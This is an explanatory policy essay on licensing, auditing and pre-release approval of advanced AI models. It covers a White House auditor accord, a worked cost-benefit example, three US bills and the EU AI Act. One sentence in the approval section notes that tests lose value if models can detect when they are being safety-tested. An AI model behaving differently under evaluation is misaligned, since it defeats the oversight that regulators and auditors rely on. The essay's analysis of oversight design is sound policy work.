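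*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies' minimum standards for technical safety controls aren't due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

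An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends licensed verifiers by comparing them with the institutions that check aircraft, medicines and company accounts. Accounting is an awkward comparison because companies normally choose and pay their auditors. Medicines are a better precedent for a strict system because a government agency has the final say.

### Approval before release

When a model needs approval before release, a regulator decides for buyers whether it is safe enough to sell. The regulator can also count harm to outsiders, which buyers ignore, and it acts before the harm happens, so the developer's ability to pay damages matters less.

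The benefit of licensing depends on how well the regulator's test separates dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose each new AI system is worth 100 to its users, but 5% of systems would do 2,000 in harm. If developers release them all, the average gain is zero. A test that stops 80% of the dangerous systems and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones raises the average gain to 66.5. If it stopped 10% of both the dangerous and the safe systems, the gain would be zero again. Delay also reduces the benefit. If a model would be in use for only a year and approval takes up the first three months, users lose a quarter of its value. Approval is also less valuable if models can detect the safety tests or if the tests miss rare failures.

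By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who tests | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before it releases an advanced model |
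| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, but without binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet government safety standards |

According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That approach is officially voluntary, but the Commerce Department's order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 in June showed that developers can't always ignore it. A law could at least specify in advance what developers have to prove.

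The FRONTIER Act would require less of developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which would have set heavier duties for larger developers and uniform national standards for audits and incident reports. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the proposal. OpenAI may have done so because it wants credible audits, or because it prefers them to a system in which the government can refuse approval.

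The SAFE AI Act would cover more of the danger, because its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Approval only at release would have done little about the break-ins of 2026, most of which happened during tests. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require approval before release. This avoids a queue for approval, though developers do much of the testing themselves.

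In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They argue that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies choose. The White House accord, for example, is voluntary, so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law.

One argument against licensing is that government officials understand AI less well than developers do and may write outdated rules, which is why Hadfield and Clark favor private regulators. Ball also fears that a single powerful regulator would attract every group that wants to slow AI down, including professions that want to keep AI out of their work. Several licensed private regulators would be harder for one group to control, but developers could then look for the most lenient one.

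A government that approves AI models also buys them. After the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, a regulator in the same government might favour developers that were more willing to accept military terms. Congress could reduce this risk by tying approval to published safety tests and letting developers appeal to a court. But these rules would also make it harder for the regulator to stop a model over a danger the tests didn't cover.
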